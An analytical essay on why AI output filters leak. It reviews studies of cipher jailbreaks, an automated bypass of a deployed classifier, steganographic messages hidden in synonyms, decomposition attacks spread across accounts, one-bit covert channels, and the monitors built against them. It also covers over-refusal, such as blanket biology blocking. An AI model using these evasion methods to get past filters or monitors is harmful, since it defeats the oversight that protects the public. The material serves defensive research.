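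*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks lowered models' scores by up to 91%, and that more capable models did not lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested newer models and found that the more capable ones did lose less. They tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five Claude models and five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they asked the questions in ten ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 with the most time to think lost 7.7%.

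Much of the improvement came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance still fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests knowledge. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training showed a loss of 40%.

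These figures probably understate how much worse a model performs when it writes a long answer in code. Most of the ciphers disguised the question, only some disguised the answer, and the model had to give only a letter for grading. Writing a page of exact quantities in an invented alphabet is harder than picking a multiple-choice option. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the models all came from one company.

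However, a model with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model has written, can leave the encoding to ordinary software and may lose very little. Glukhov and colleagues point out that such tools also satisfy their assumption that the model can carry out any rewriting. The model would normally have to give the tool a readable answer first, so a provider that checks its tools' inputs has another chance to block the answer.

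Zhu and colleagues also compared how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. The elaborate ciphers that succeeded more than half the time reduced the model's ability by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever succeeded. But one automated search found text that got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%. The text didn't disguise the question, so the classifier misjudged an exchange it could read. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to weaken a model when they argue that it is safe to release. That seems right to me, and I give their recommendation more weight because they work for Anthropic, whose own classifier they got past.

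### A security problem, or a matter of measurement?

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that providers should treat filtering model output as a security problem and stop expecting better machine learning to solve it. A more intelligent classifier doesn't help when the answer lacks the information needed to understand it. They recommended the methods that security engineers use for problems they can't fully solve, such as access controls and user monitoring.

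They also asked for openness about how filters work. Security engineers generally hold, following Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a defence should work even against an attacker who knows its design. Anthropic was partly open about its system. It described the architecture to the people it paid to attack it, but Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system.

The reply is that a defence can be good enough without a guarantee. The 2024 version of the theorem paper itself acknowledges that the field may settle for empirical demonstrations of safety. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find, and that its public demonstration made attackers' work easier than usual. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers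 unchanged all week, when it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the gaps those users found. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against each new model to catch any old method that works again.

In the argument that partial protection helps, Sharma and colleagues model building a weapon as a long series of steps, each of which needs a correct answer. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each step has a 60% chance of success, an amateur who needs detailed answers for ten steps has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of getting them all, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

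This works only if the steps are independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and they aren't independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak. That attacker gets nearly every answer, so the 0.6% rises to nearly 100%. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that attackers don't have a universal jailbreak.

The US Department of Defense also accepted less than a guarantee when it tolerated covert channels slower than 1 bit per second. But engineers can calculate the capacity of a known channel, while red-teaming gives no upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. It shows only that particular people failed to find an attack in the time they had, and 1,736 hours of red-teaming is about one person's working year. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for their final system. In May, Zhu and colleagues described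 the automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers as universal.

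## What happens when everything the inspector cannot read is blocked?

The insurance employee can defeat most content rules by putting her spreadsheet of 4,000 customers in a password-protected archive before she emails it. The firm's mail server can't open the archive, but it can detect that the archive is locked because the zip format marks encrypted files. It can usually read the file names too. The firm therefore has to decide in advance what the server should do with files it can't read.

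An inspector that blocks whatever it can't judge fails closed, and one that lets it through fails open. Electronic door locks are also designed to do one or the other. In a power cut, some stay locked and others unlock so that people can get out, and one building may sensibly use both.

### Settings for locked files and failed scans

Administrators of Microsoft's mail service can write a rule for any attachment that needs a password. The rule first recognised Office documents and zip files, and Microsoft added PDFs in 2024. On employees' computers, first on Windows and later on Macs, administrators can also set conditions for documents that the DLP software can't scan or hasn't finished scanning. In 2025 Microsoft introduced a restriction that covers every file type its endpoint software can't scan, so firms no longer have to think of each type in advance.

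Scans also fail on files that the software can normally read. A large document may take too long, or a busy service may limit how much it scans (throttling). Microsoft (2026) announced a feature for Exchange Online, its hosted mail service, that lets rules respond to timeouts, throttling and other scan errors. The feature is off by default. Microsoft warned that administrators who turn it on may see more alerts, because the software will report previously undetected failures. Some firms with a rule against emailing card numbers have presumably sent mail that the rule never checked.

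Microsoft's example rules block a message if the software finds a card number. If the scan times out, they only record the event, so the message goes out and an administrator can look into it afterwards. Forcepoint, another DLP vendor, also leaves this choice to the customer. Its *Use Case 4* explains how to build a separate, optional rule for mail whose DLP check ended in an error.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check the prompts developers send to coding agents. The tool fails closed, meaning it blocks a prompt if the checker doesn't reply within ten seconds, the network fails, or the reply isn't in the expected format. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer".

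That is true of one prompt, but when the checking service goes down, every prompt fails at once, and 200 developers may lose their agents for an afternoon. Some of them will look for a way to switch the tool off. If the tool fails open instead, anyone who can make the scanner time out, for instance with an enormous file, can also switch off the inspection. The better choice depends on who can cause the failures. If they come from a vendor's outages, a firm loses little by letting mail through and logging it, but if the sender can trigger them, failing open protects only against accidental leaks.

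### How exceptions wear the rule down

Suppose the insurance firm blocks every locked attachment, incoming or outgoing. Hospitals lock the medical reports they send it because they have a duty to protect them, and lawyers and auditors lock their files for the same reason. If 300 of the firm's 100,000 daily messages carry a locked file and each file takes three minutes to check, staff will spend 15 hours a day on checks. The firm will soon exempt the hospitals and then the lawyers.

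The firm's own staff also lock files, often because their employer has told them to protect personal data. In *Mailflow Rules and Office 365 Message Encryption*, a post on Microsoft's forum for administrators, an administrator describes a rule meant to stop staff from emailing social security and driving licence numbers outside the organisation unless the message is encrypted or the attachment is password-protected. The administrator had dropped a DLP policy because it didn't support those exceptions. The new rule accepted password-protected attachments but still rejected mail that staff had encrypted in Outlook.

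The exception is reasonable if the firm mainly fears accidents. A locked file sent to the wrong address does little harm, because the stranger who gets it has no password. But the exception covers exactly the messages that the software can't read. The insurance employee qualifies by locking her spreadsheet, as can anyone else who wants to steal data, so the rule now stops only people who forget to encrypt.

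Exceptions also tend to accumulate, since the firm hears complaints about blocked files but not about leaks. A hospital will phone if its report bounces, but nobody complains when an archive carries customer records to a private mailbox because, as Lampson pointed out, the victim of a leak usually sees no sign of it.

Employees who can't get an exception may send the data another way, such as through a personal file-sharing account or a phone photo of the screen. A strict email rule can therefore leave a firm knowing less about its data than a loose rule with a log. This makes Microsoft's choice to record failed scans seem less careless, provided someone reads the log.

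### A classifier has no result for "unreadable"

A firm can at least write a rule about locked archives, because the file format shows that they are locked. A chatbot provider can't so easily write a rule about text its classifier doesn't understand, because a semantic classifier returns a probability of harm for any text. If it returns 2% for a block of Base64, the provider can't tell from the number whether the classifier decoded the text and found it harmless or failed to decode it. PolicyGuard's fail-closed rule doesn't solve this. It covers missing or garbled verdicts, but a classifier can return a clear verdict on text that it misread.

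*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested whether guard models, language models that check prompts or answers, block encoded prompts merely because of their format. The researchers found no case of a guard blocking a prompt it hadn't decoded. In the nine pairings where they couldn't reliably tell whether the guard had decoded the text, the guard blocked nothing. These guards therefore fail open on whatever they can't read. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the researchers used a probe to infer whether a guard had decoded a prompt and chose the most generous reading of it, which they acknowledge makes their result easier to obtain.

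At least one deployed filter behaves differently. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) tested how four language models handle hidden messages, some in plain text and some in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The provider's filter stopped 87 of the 320 main sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 87 involved ROT13, and 42 were harmless while 45 were harmful. The filters stopped none of the 512 plain-text sessions across the four models, and no sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

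The Claude filter seems to have reacted to the cipher more than to the message, since it stopped harmless and harmful sessions in nearly equal numbers. The other three models had the opposite policy, or none. Puzzle fans use the ROT13 cipher to hide spoilers, so a provider that blocks it automatically will stop many people who mean no harm. The study wasn't a test of filters, though, and we can't tell from the results which rule stopped the sessions.

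Providers can also screen requests before the model responds. Microsoft's 2024 documentation lists requests for encoded output as a form of prompt attack, which an optional classifier can detect. The classifier will also flag requests from some programmers who need a web address in URL encoding.

### What providers do with an answer they distrust

When a provider's filter flags an answer or can't classify it, the provider can pass the answer, block it, rewrite it, or hand the request to another model. In 2026 the large providers report using all of these except rewriting, and OpenAI also pauses some tasks so that a person can decide.

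According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter on its Azure service is down or too slow, the customer's application receives the unchecked answer anyway, with an error message in the accompanying data. Microsoft advises developers to look for that message. They can fail closed by discarding any answer that carries it, but the default is to fail open, as it is for scan errors in Microsoft's mail service. When the filter works and finds harmful content in the prompt, the application gets an error. When it finds harmful content in the answer, the application usually gets nothing, or the text stops partway if the answer is streaming.

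OpenAI began sending some requests to a weaker model when it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having a high capability for hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and accepted that some of the affected requests would be for legitimate work or work unrelated to security. At first many of the checks applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead.

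Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes different responses for different subjects in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a request looks like offensive hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. If a question to Opus 5.5 about virology or toxicology could serve both research and weapons, Opus 5 answers it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning without passing them to another model.

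In Anthropic's own apps, the switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off. A notice appears, a label names the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers using Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses the model, receive only a refusal unless they set up the switch themselves. They can name up to three substitute models, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the substitute is overloaded, they still receive the refusal.

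The checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but an accountant whose agent opens a web page that triggers the switch may get the weaker model for the rest of the job.

Handing the request to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less harmful. A chemist who asks an innocent question gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, and a poisoner can learn less from the weaker model. That model may also be worse at writing in cipher, since Zhu and colleagues found that less capable Claude models lost more of their ability when using ciphers. But switching models helps only when the danger comes from the model's abilities. It doesn't help if the answer contains a stolen customer record, because the weaker model can copy the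 record just as accurately.

A classifier sometimes fires when part of the answer is already on the user's screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. But if a developer has set up a substitute and the answer is streaming, the substitute continues from the partial text, and the user keeps what they have already received. If the answer isn't streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the substitute starts over.

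For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitors that look for unauthorised actions by the model. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, where there may be nobody to ask, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that don't seem related to security.

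### Blocking a whole subject

The most complete example of failing closed in 2026 involved text that Anthropic's classifiers could read but couldn't yet sort, harmless from dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology and passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why such questions are hard to sort. Scientists have to grow a dangerous virus to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of the blood pressure drug captopril first isolated toxic components of snake venom. A poisoner can present his questions as the same kind of research.

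Anthropic knew that the rule would frustrate many honest users, but judged that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, including people who had no interest in biology. In August 2026 it announced new classifiers, trained on a rewritten set of rules with much more detail on harmless uses. In its own tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifiers still catch what the old ones were meant to catch, roughly 85% of the earlier switches were unnecessary. Fable 5 still switches to the weaker model for questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional drug research.

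The insurance firm loosened its rule on locked files by adding exemptions. Anthropic instead narrowed the rule itself, which is better if the company has tested the new boundary properly. It says it checked that the new classifiers still generally respond to harmful content, but it published no figure for missed requests alongside the 85%. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model became less safe as it became more convenient, or by how much.

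Users also object to safeguards they can't see. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, an online discussion page, quotes a post in which Anthropic's developer account promised that Fable 5 would visibly switch models when it detected certain requests about building language models. A programmer who gets a poor answer without explanation may waste a day looking for a fault in her own work. Secrecy still has some value, because a visible switch lets an attacker know he has been noticed.

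People who can't get an answer may go elsewhere, as employees do when their email is blocked. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra may refuse a user who wants help finding and fixing a security hole, because the request resembles an attack. According to Fortune, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that such refusals had forced it to use an alternative.

### Harmless answers that look unreadable

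A rule against answers that the filter can't read would affect many people who have never tried to hide anything. Programmers are the largest group. Their answers may contain Base64, which web pages use to embed small pictures, as well as hash values, encryption keys or code compressed to make a page load faster. According to an answer on a Microsoft support forum, the Azure filter can occasionally block or cut off even ordinary, harmless source code because of patterns the model detects in it.

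Blocking everything a filter cannot read could stop scientists from getting DNA and protein sequences and chess players from getting lists of moves. Speakers of less common languages have a worse problem, because the filter may find their ordinary sentences hard to judge. In 2024 Microsoft stated that it had trained and tested its models for detecting hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and that quality might vary in others. The eight included English, German and Japanese, but not Welsh or Yoruba. A provider that blocked everything its classifier read poorly would shut out most of the world's languages, but letting them all through would give attackers thousands of languages in which the filter may be weaker.

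Agents also produce files. If the insurance employee asks an agent to turn 200 claims into a spreadsheet, she receives an Excel file, which is a zip archive. The provider can unpack it and read the cells, but, like DLP scanners, it will have trouble with nested archives and with data that could be either compressed or encrypted.

The provider has an advantage over a mail server because it runs the model that writes the answer. It can discard a coded answer, have the model write the same thing in plain text and check that instead. If the programmer needs Base64, ordinary software can do the conversion after the check. This would work for many harmless uses, though it takes extra computing, and it fails where the user needs the model itself to work in the unusual form, as in a lesson on ciphers.

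Blocking everything the inspector cannot read would also miss disguised answers that are readable. Anthropic, for example, found models calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

### One million answers

How often honest people would suffer from such a rule depends mostly on how rare the attackers are. Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers in a day, and 100 of them are harmful and encoded. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both figures sound good. The detector raises 90 true alarms, and it also raises

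999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

false ones. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, which is fewer than one in a hundred.

People tend to expect a figure near 90%, because they read the detector's catch rate as the chance that an alarm is correct. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which here is the share of harmful answers in all the traffic. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to alarms for computer break-ins. The table shows the effect of different improvements to the detector.

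| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every true case would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. Only a lower false-positive rate helps, and it has to fall a hundredfold before about half the alarms are correct. Anthropic's best system refused 0.05% of production requests, or 500 in a million, and even a detector with a rate that low would raise several false alarms for every true one. Anthropic's classifiers also look for dangerous subjects, whereas a detector of unreadable answers would have to avoid flagging ordinary code, DNA sequences and Welsh.

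The provider's response to an alarm determines whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable. If reviewers spend two minutes on each alarm, one day's traffic takes 336 hours to review, or 42 people working an eight-hour day. If the provider blocks the answers, it stops 90 harmful ones but leaves 9,999 users with nothing. If it hands the requests to a weaker model, those 9,999 users get an answer that is probably adequate. Using the weaker model seems acceptable when the subject is nerve agents, but not when it is rude jokes.

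The base rate also differs between groups of users. Among accounts that have already set off several alarms, perhaps one answer in ten is harmful. Then 1,000 answers contain 100 harmful ones, and the same detector raises 90 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct. This is a good argument for judging the account along with the answer. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, which refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. An honest user whom OpenAI puts in that group by mistake will be worse off, because each of her answers is then treated as suspect.

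The calculation so far also counts each harmful answer once, but an attacker can try again. If the detector misses one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. Anthropic tries to make repeated attempts expensive by charging for refusals in biology, even if the model has written nothing, and for blocked attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It doesn't charge for early refusals on hacking, because it charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives.

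### Rewriting every answer

In rewriting, a second model rewords every answer before the user sees it, so the provider doesn't have to decide which answers to suspect. An active warden does the same when it overwrites unused header fields in every packet. Rewording should keep the meaning of an answer but remove any message hidden in the choice of words. This defends against hidden messages in fluent text, but not against text in a cipher. Rewording Base64 only breaks it, which harms programmers who use it as much as attackers.

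Dimgba and Williams tested how well this works. They had two small open models write 160 answers to everyday and technical prompts, then hid a short message in each answer in up to three ways. One method chose between agreed synonyms, so that "big" might mean 0 and "large" might mean 1. Another steered the model's choice of tokens to hide one bit in each. The third added invisible characters, which a simple rule can delete, so it served mainly as a check. The main results use the 104 answers that could carry all three kinds of message.

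In one condition, a small language model then reworded all of the answers. In the other two, it reworded only those a detector had flagged. The detector was set to flag about 1% of clean answers in one of these conditions and to strike the best overall balance on the researchers' test data in the other. The table gives the number of answers out of 104 in each case.

| | Rewrite every answer | Rewrite if a sensitive detector flags it | Rewrite if a cautious detector flags it |
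|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriting was the same in all three conditions, so the fall from 103 to 1 comes entirely from the detector. Swapping one synonym for another hardly changes the statistics of a text. Given one answer with a synonym message and one clean answer, the detector scored the first as more suspicious only 73% of the time, compared with 99% for token-choice messages. Guessing would give 50%. A better rewriter wouldn't have helped, because it would never have received the other 103 answers.

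The sensitive setting altered 35 of 104 clean answers. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would reword about 336,000 harmless ones. The researchers also tuned this setting on data that was three-quarters attacks, so the cautious setting is the realistic one for traffic where attacks are rare.

They also simulated an attacker who had four rounds and could switch from one method to the other when a message failed to get through. By the last round, attackers who switched were getting a total of 19 bits through across 48 answers, compared with 10 for those who always repeated the same attempt. The gain came from only six of the 48 answers and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only a hint. Every success used synonyms, the method the detector was worst at finding. Making the rewriting random, so that attackers couldn't predict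 it, brought no clear benefit.

The hidden messages were very short. A synonym message held between one and four bits, and about a third of the original answers had no suitable word to swap. One bit is enough to tell a friend that a takeover is going ahead, but a 256-bit encryption key would need at least 64 answers, even if every message got through. However, Dimgba and Williams counted a message as stopped if the receiver failed to recover all of it, so part of a longer message might survive. They tested small models, one main rewriter and a fixed list of methods, and an attacker who invents new methods may do better.

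No human checked how much the rewriter damaged honest answers. The 16 clean answers it altered in the four-round test had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means no change, but the same model reworded the answers and calculated the score. An answer could score 0.96 and still contain a changed dose in medical advice or a broken line in a program, and a provider that rewrote every answer would need to know how often that happens.

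## What if forbidden content leaves in small, harmless-looking pieces?

Most inspectors check one message at a time, so a sender can get past them by spreading the data over many messages. A DLP rule that blocked every email containing a customer record would stop a lot of ordinary business, so firms commonly set a threshold. Suppose the insurance firm lets staff send up to nine records in an email and blocks ten or more. The employee with 4,000 records can send them in 445 emails, which takes 23 working days at 20 emails a day. Each email looks like one a claims handler might send to a hospital.

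The firm can instead count records over a longer period. Websense advertised its "Drip DLP" feature for slow leaks like this. A limit of 100 records per employee per month would stretch the theft to 40 months, but some claims handlers have to send more than that, so the firm would need exceptions for them. The count also works only if the firm knows which messages belong together. Four colleagues who split the records would each have their own limit and could finish in ten months.

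### Databases that answer only harmless questions

Designers of statistical databases have struggled with a similar problem since the 1970s. Suppose the firm's staff database gives salary totals for groups but never a single salary. Somebody asks for the total for the 30 people in the Denver office, which is $1,860,000, and then for the total for everyone there except the office manager, which is $1,765,000. The difference, $95,000, is the manager's salary.

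Query restriction means refusing certain questions. A rule against small groups doesn't help here, because both groups are large. The database could also refuse any group that overlaps heavily with an earlier one, but then anyone who had asked for the company total could no longer get a department's total.

Another defence is to add a random error, called noise, to each answer. With a typical error of $20,000, the Denver total is still accurate to about 1%, but the difference between the two totals is off by about $28,000. If the database picks a new error each time, however, someone can cut the error in the difference to about $2,800 by asking both questions 100 times and averaging the answers. Reusing the same error for the same question prevents this, but people can get around it by describing the same group in different ways. Differential privacy, the modern form of this defence, therefore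 limits how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person. Each answer uses up part of the limit, and eventually the database has to stop answering.

An auditing database records its past answers and refuses any question whose answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. It would refuse the second Denver question. But a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the database has disclosed that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carl is $50,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary of Ana and Ben. If that is also $50,000, the database answers, because doing so doesn't reveal anyone's salary. If it is lower, Carl must earn $50,000, so the database refuses, and anyone who knows the rule can work out Carl's salary from the refusal.

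Auditing also depends on knowing who is asking. Two employees can each ask one of the Denver questions and share the answers. If the database prevents this by auditing everyone's questions together, it will soon refuse most people.

### Splitting a request to a language model

Decomposition means obtaining forbidden content from language models as separate pieces, each of which is permitted. Imagine a chatbot that must not explain how to make lemonade. In one conversation, a user asks how to get the most juice from a lemon. From another account, she asks how to dissolve sugar in cold water, and she asks a different company's chatbot what balance of sweet and sour people like in a drink. Bakers and bartenders ask the same questions every day. She then combines the answers herself, where no filter can monitor her.

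In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described "mosaic prompts", requests that each ask for a permitted piece of a forbidden text. The user supplies the structure that joins the pieces. Any text can be broken down into permitted pieces, because a useful model has to be able to write single letters. Glukhov and colleagues also note that Isaac Asimov thought of a similar loophole, in which several robots that may not harm people each do something innocent and together poison someone.

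Criminals already split harmful work into harmless-looking requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers targeted thirty victims with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used separate software to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Fraudsters have also used language models to get remote jobs under false identities, asking separately for cover letters and for answers to interview questions. We can't tell from either case how much the splitting helped.

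### How much does it help?

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reported an early experiment in which weak models did best on malicious tasks when a stronger model solved related harmless ones for them. The pairs also beat the stronger models working alone. But according to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), strong models don't refuse the example tasks from that study, so an attacker had little reason to split the tasks up.

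The 2025 study used harder questions. The researchers had a strong model write thousands of questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, small models got wrong, and three capable models answered the same way. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question up, a stronger model answered the parts, and the small model worked out the final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. For the last column, the researchers also trained the small model on 700 examples of splitting harmless questions.

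| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting raised the score most for the models that refused most often. It lowered the score on questions that models answer without refusing, so the gain came from getting around refusals, not from a general benefit of working in steps.

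The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% makes the effect look larger than it is, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers and guessing among four options gives 25%. The small model scored about 30% without help, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points, which is still a lot. GPT-5 also refused about half of the pieces, so many of them can't have looked entirely harmless.

Later studies moved from questions to agents. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as falsifying records, that break down into six steps on average. Three guard models, shown one step at a time, rated about 97% of the steps harmless. Leading agents usually refused the whole tasks but far fewer of the individual steps.

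In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but 37–40% with the copies' help. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught nearly every attack that split the work within a single conversation.

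### One bit per question

Even a filter that lets a chatbot reply only "yes" or "no" can leak. Each reply carries up to one bit, so a patient user can learn a great deal by asking many questions, as in the game of twenty questions. Glukhov and colleagues show that if a filter allows two different answers, however harmless, a model that follows instructions can use one to stand for 0 and the other for 1, and so pass on any text over many conversations. A filter stops this completely only if it allows a single answer, just as a single fixed price stopped Lampson's tax program from leaking through its bill.

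Extracting a text one bit at a time takes many queries. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950. A text of 12,000 characters, or about four pages, therefore needs some 12,000 queries. At ten seconds each, they take about 33 hours. If a rate limit caps the account at 100 queries a day, the same text takes 120 days.

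The real number of queries is probably higher. One bit per character assumes nearly perfect compression, and at the usual eight bits the text needs 96,000 queries. The model would also have to write the same text in every conversation, but language models tend to word an answer differently each time. Glukhov and colleagues add that the method works only if the provider does little to check the prompts.

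The table shows how the cost falls for a user who is missing less.

| What the user is missing | Queries at one bit each | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| A text of 12,000 characters | 12,000 | 120 days |
| A paragraph of 500 characters | 500 | 5 days |
| The right value among 1,000 candidates | 10 | under 2 minutes |
| The right one of two options | 1 | 10 seconds |

A rate limit therefore hinders someone who wants a whole document but barely hinders someone who needs a few facts. Gligor similarly found that keeping a covert channel slow protects satellite images but not encryption keys. A rate limit also does little against ordinary decomposition, where each query returns a full answer instead of one bit. The attacks in the 2025 biology tests used at most 12 queries per question.

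### Looking across a user's history

To recognise a split request, a provider has to consider the pieces together. The simplest way is to reread each user's latest prompts, but an attacker can send so many harmless prompts between the harmful ones that the earlier harmful ones are no longer included. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a classifier judge them as a set.

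The better of two classifiers rated a harmful user as more suspicious than a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it judged prompts one at a time and 50% for guessing. Detection was still harder when attackers diluted harmful prompts with harmless ones. When only one in 100 of an attacker's prompts was harmful and the detector had to catch 90% of cases, 13% of its alarms were correct. That is much better than the 1.5% for single prompts, but a provider could hardly ban people on such evidence. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, a provider can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

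### Looking across accounts

Checking a user's history helps little if the user has many accounts. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues therefore groups similar requests from all users. It gives every request a suspicion score, and when a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks whether together they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this step, so most users notice no delay.

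The researchers tested it on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. When both monitors wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and an ordinary one caught 55%. That is a useful gain, but this error rate would disrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The advantage also shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and attacks are presumably much rarer than one in 100 in real traffic. Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variations of the same trick across accounts.

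In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to link requests without using accounts. Their system compares each request with all earlier ones, whoever sent them, and looks for those that serve the same purpose. They report that it caught more than 76% of malicious projects and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

Four months later, two of the same researchers published a much harder test. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, took 91 forbidden programming tasks made up of 365 pieces and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, an adapted version of TwinGate stopped no attacks. None of the nine defences they tried did much better, even one with exact information about which piece each request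 asked for. On the main test, the best defence that kept within the limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

Better classifiers wouldn't solve this. If three accounts ask the three lemonade questions, they may belong to a baker, a barman and a cook, or to one person who will combine the answers. The provider's records are the same either way, because the difference lies in what happens to the answers afterwards.

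Sun and colleagues calculated what protection then costs. The attacker needs every piece, so the provider only has to block one, preferably the piece that the fewest honest people want. If *d* honest people ask for it and the provider blocks *B* of them on average, an attacker who tries once succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − *B*/*d*

If 50 honest people ask about dissolving sugar and the provider blocks 10 of them, an attacker asking the same question succeeds 80% of the time. If he can retry from a new account, he fails only when the provider blocks him twice, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

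The provider does better when honest users rarely request the same pieces. In the most favourable test, with one honest request for each of the attacker's, one defence cut the attacker's success to 40% on the first attempt, though it rose to 84% by the fifth. It also helps if honest people keep the same accounts for a long time, because an ideal defender can then be suspicious of new accounts. In the researchers' calculation, such a defender stopped every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces. However, 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts, and 92% succeeded with sixteen.

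These results assume that attackers can open new accounts freely and that the provider can't link them. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that changing accounts costs money and can itself look suspicious, and that Anthropic disrupted the spying campaign partly by banning accounts. Payment requirements or identity checks would raise that cost. Sun and colleagues also used synthetic traffic, because public data doesn't reliably show which accounts belong to the same person or who combines the answers afterwards.

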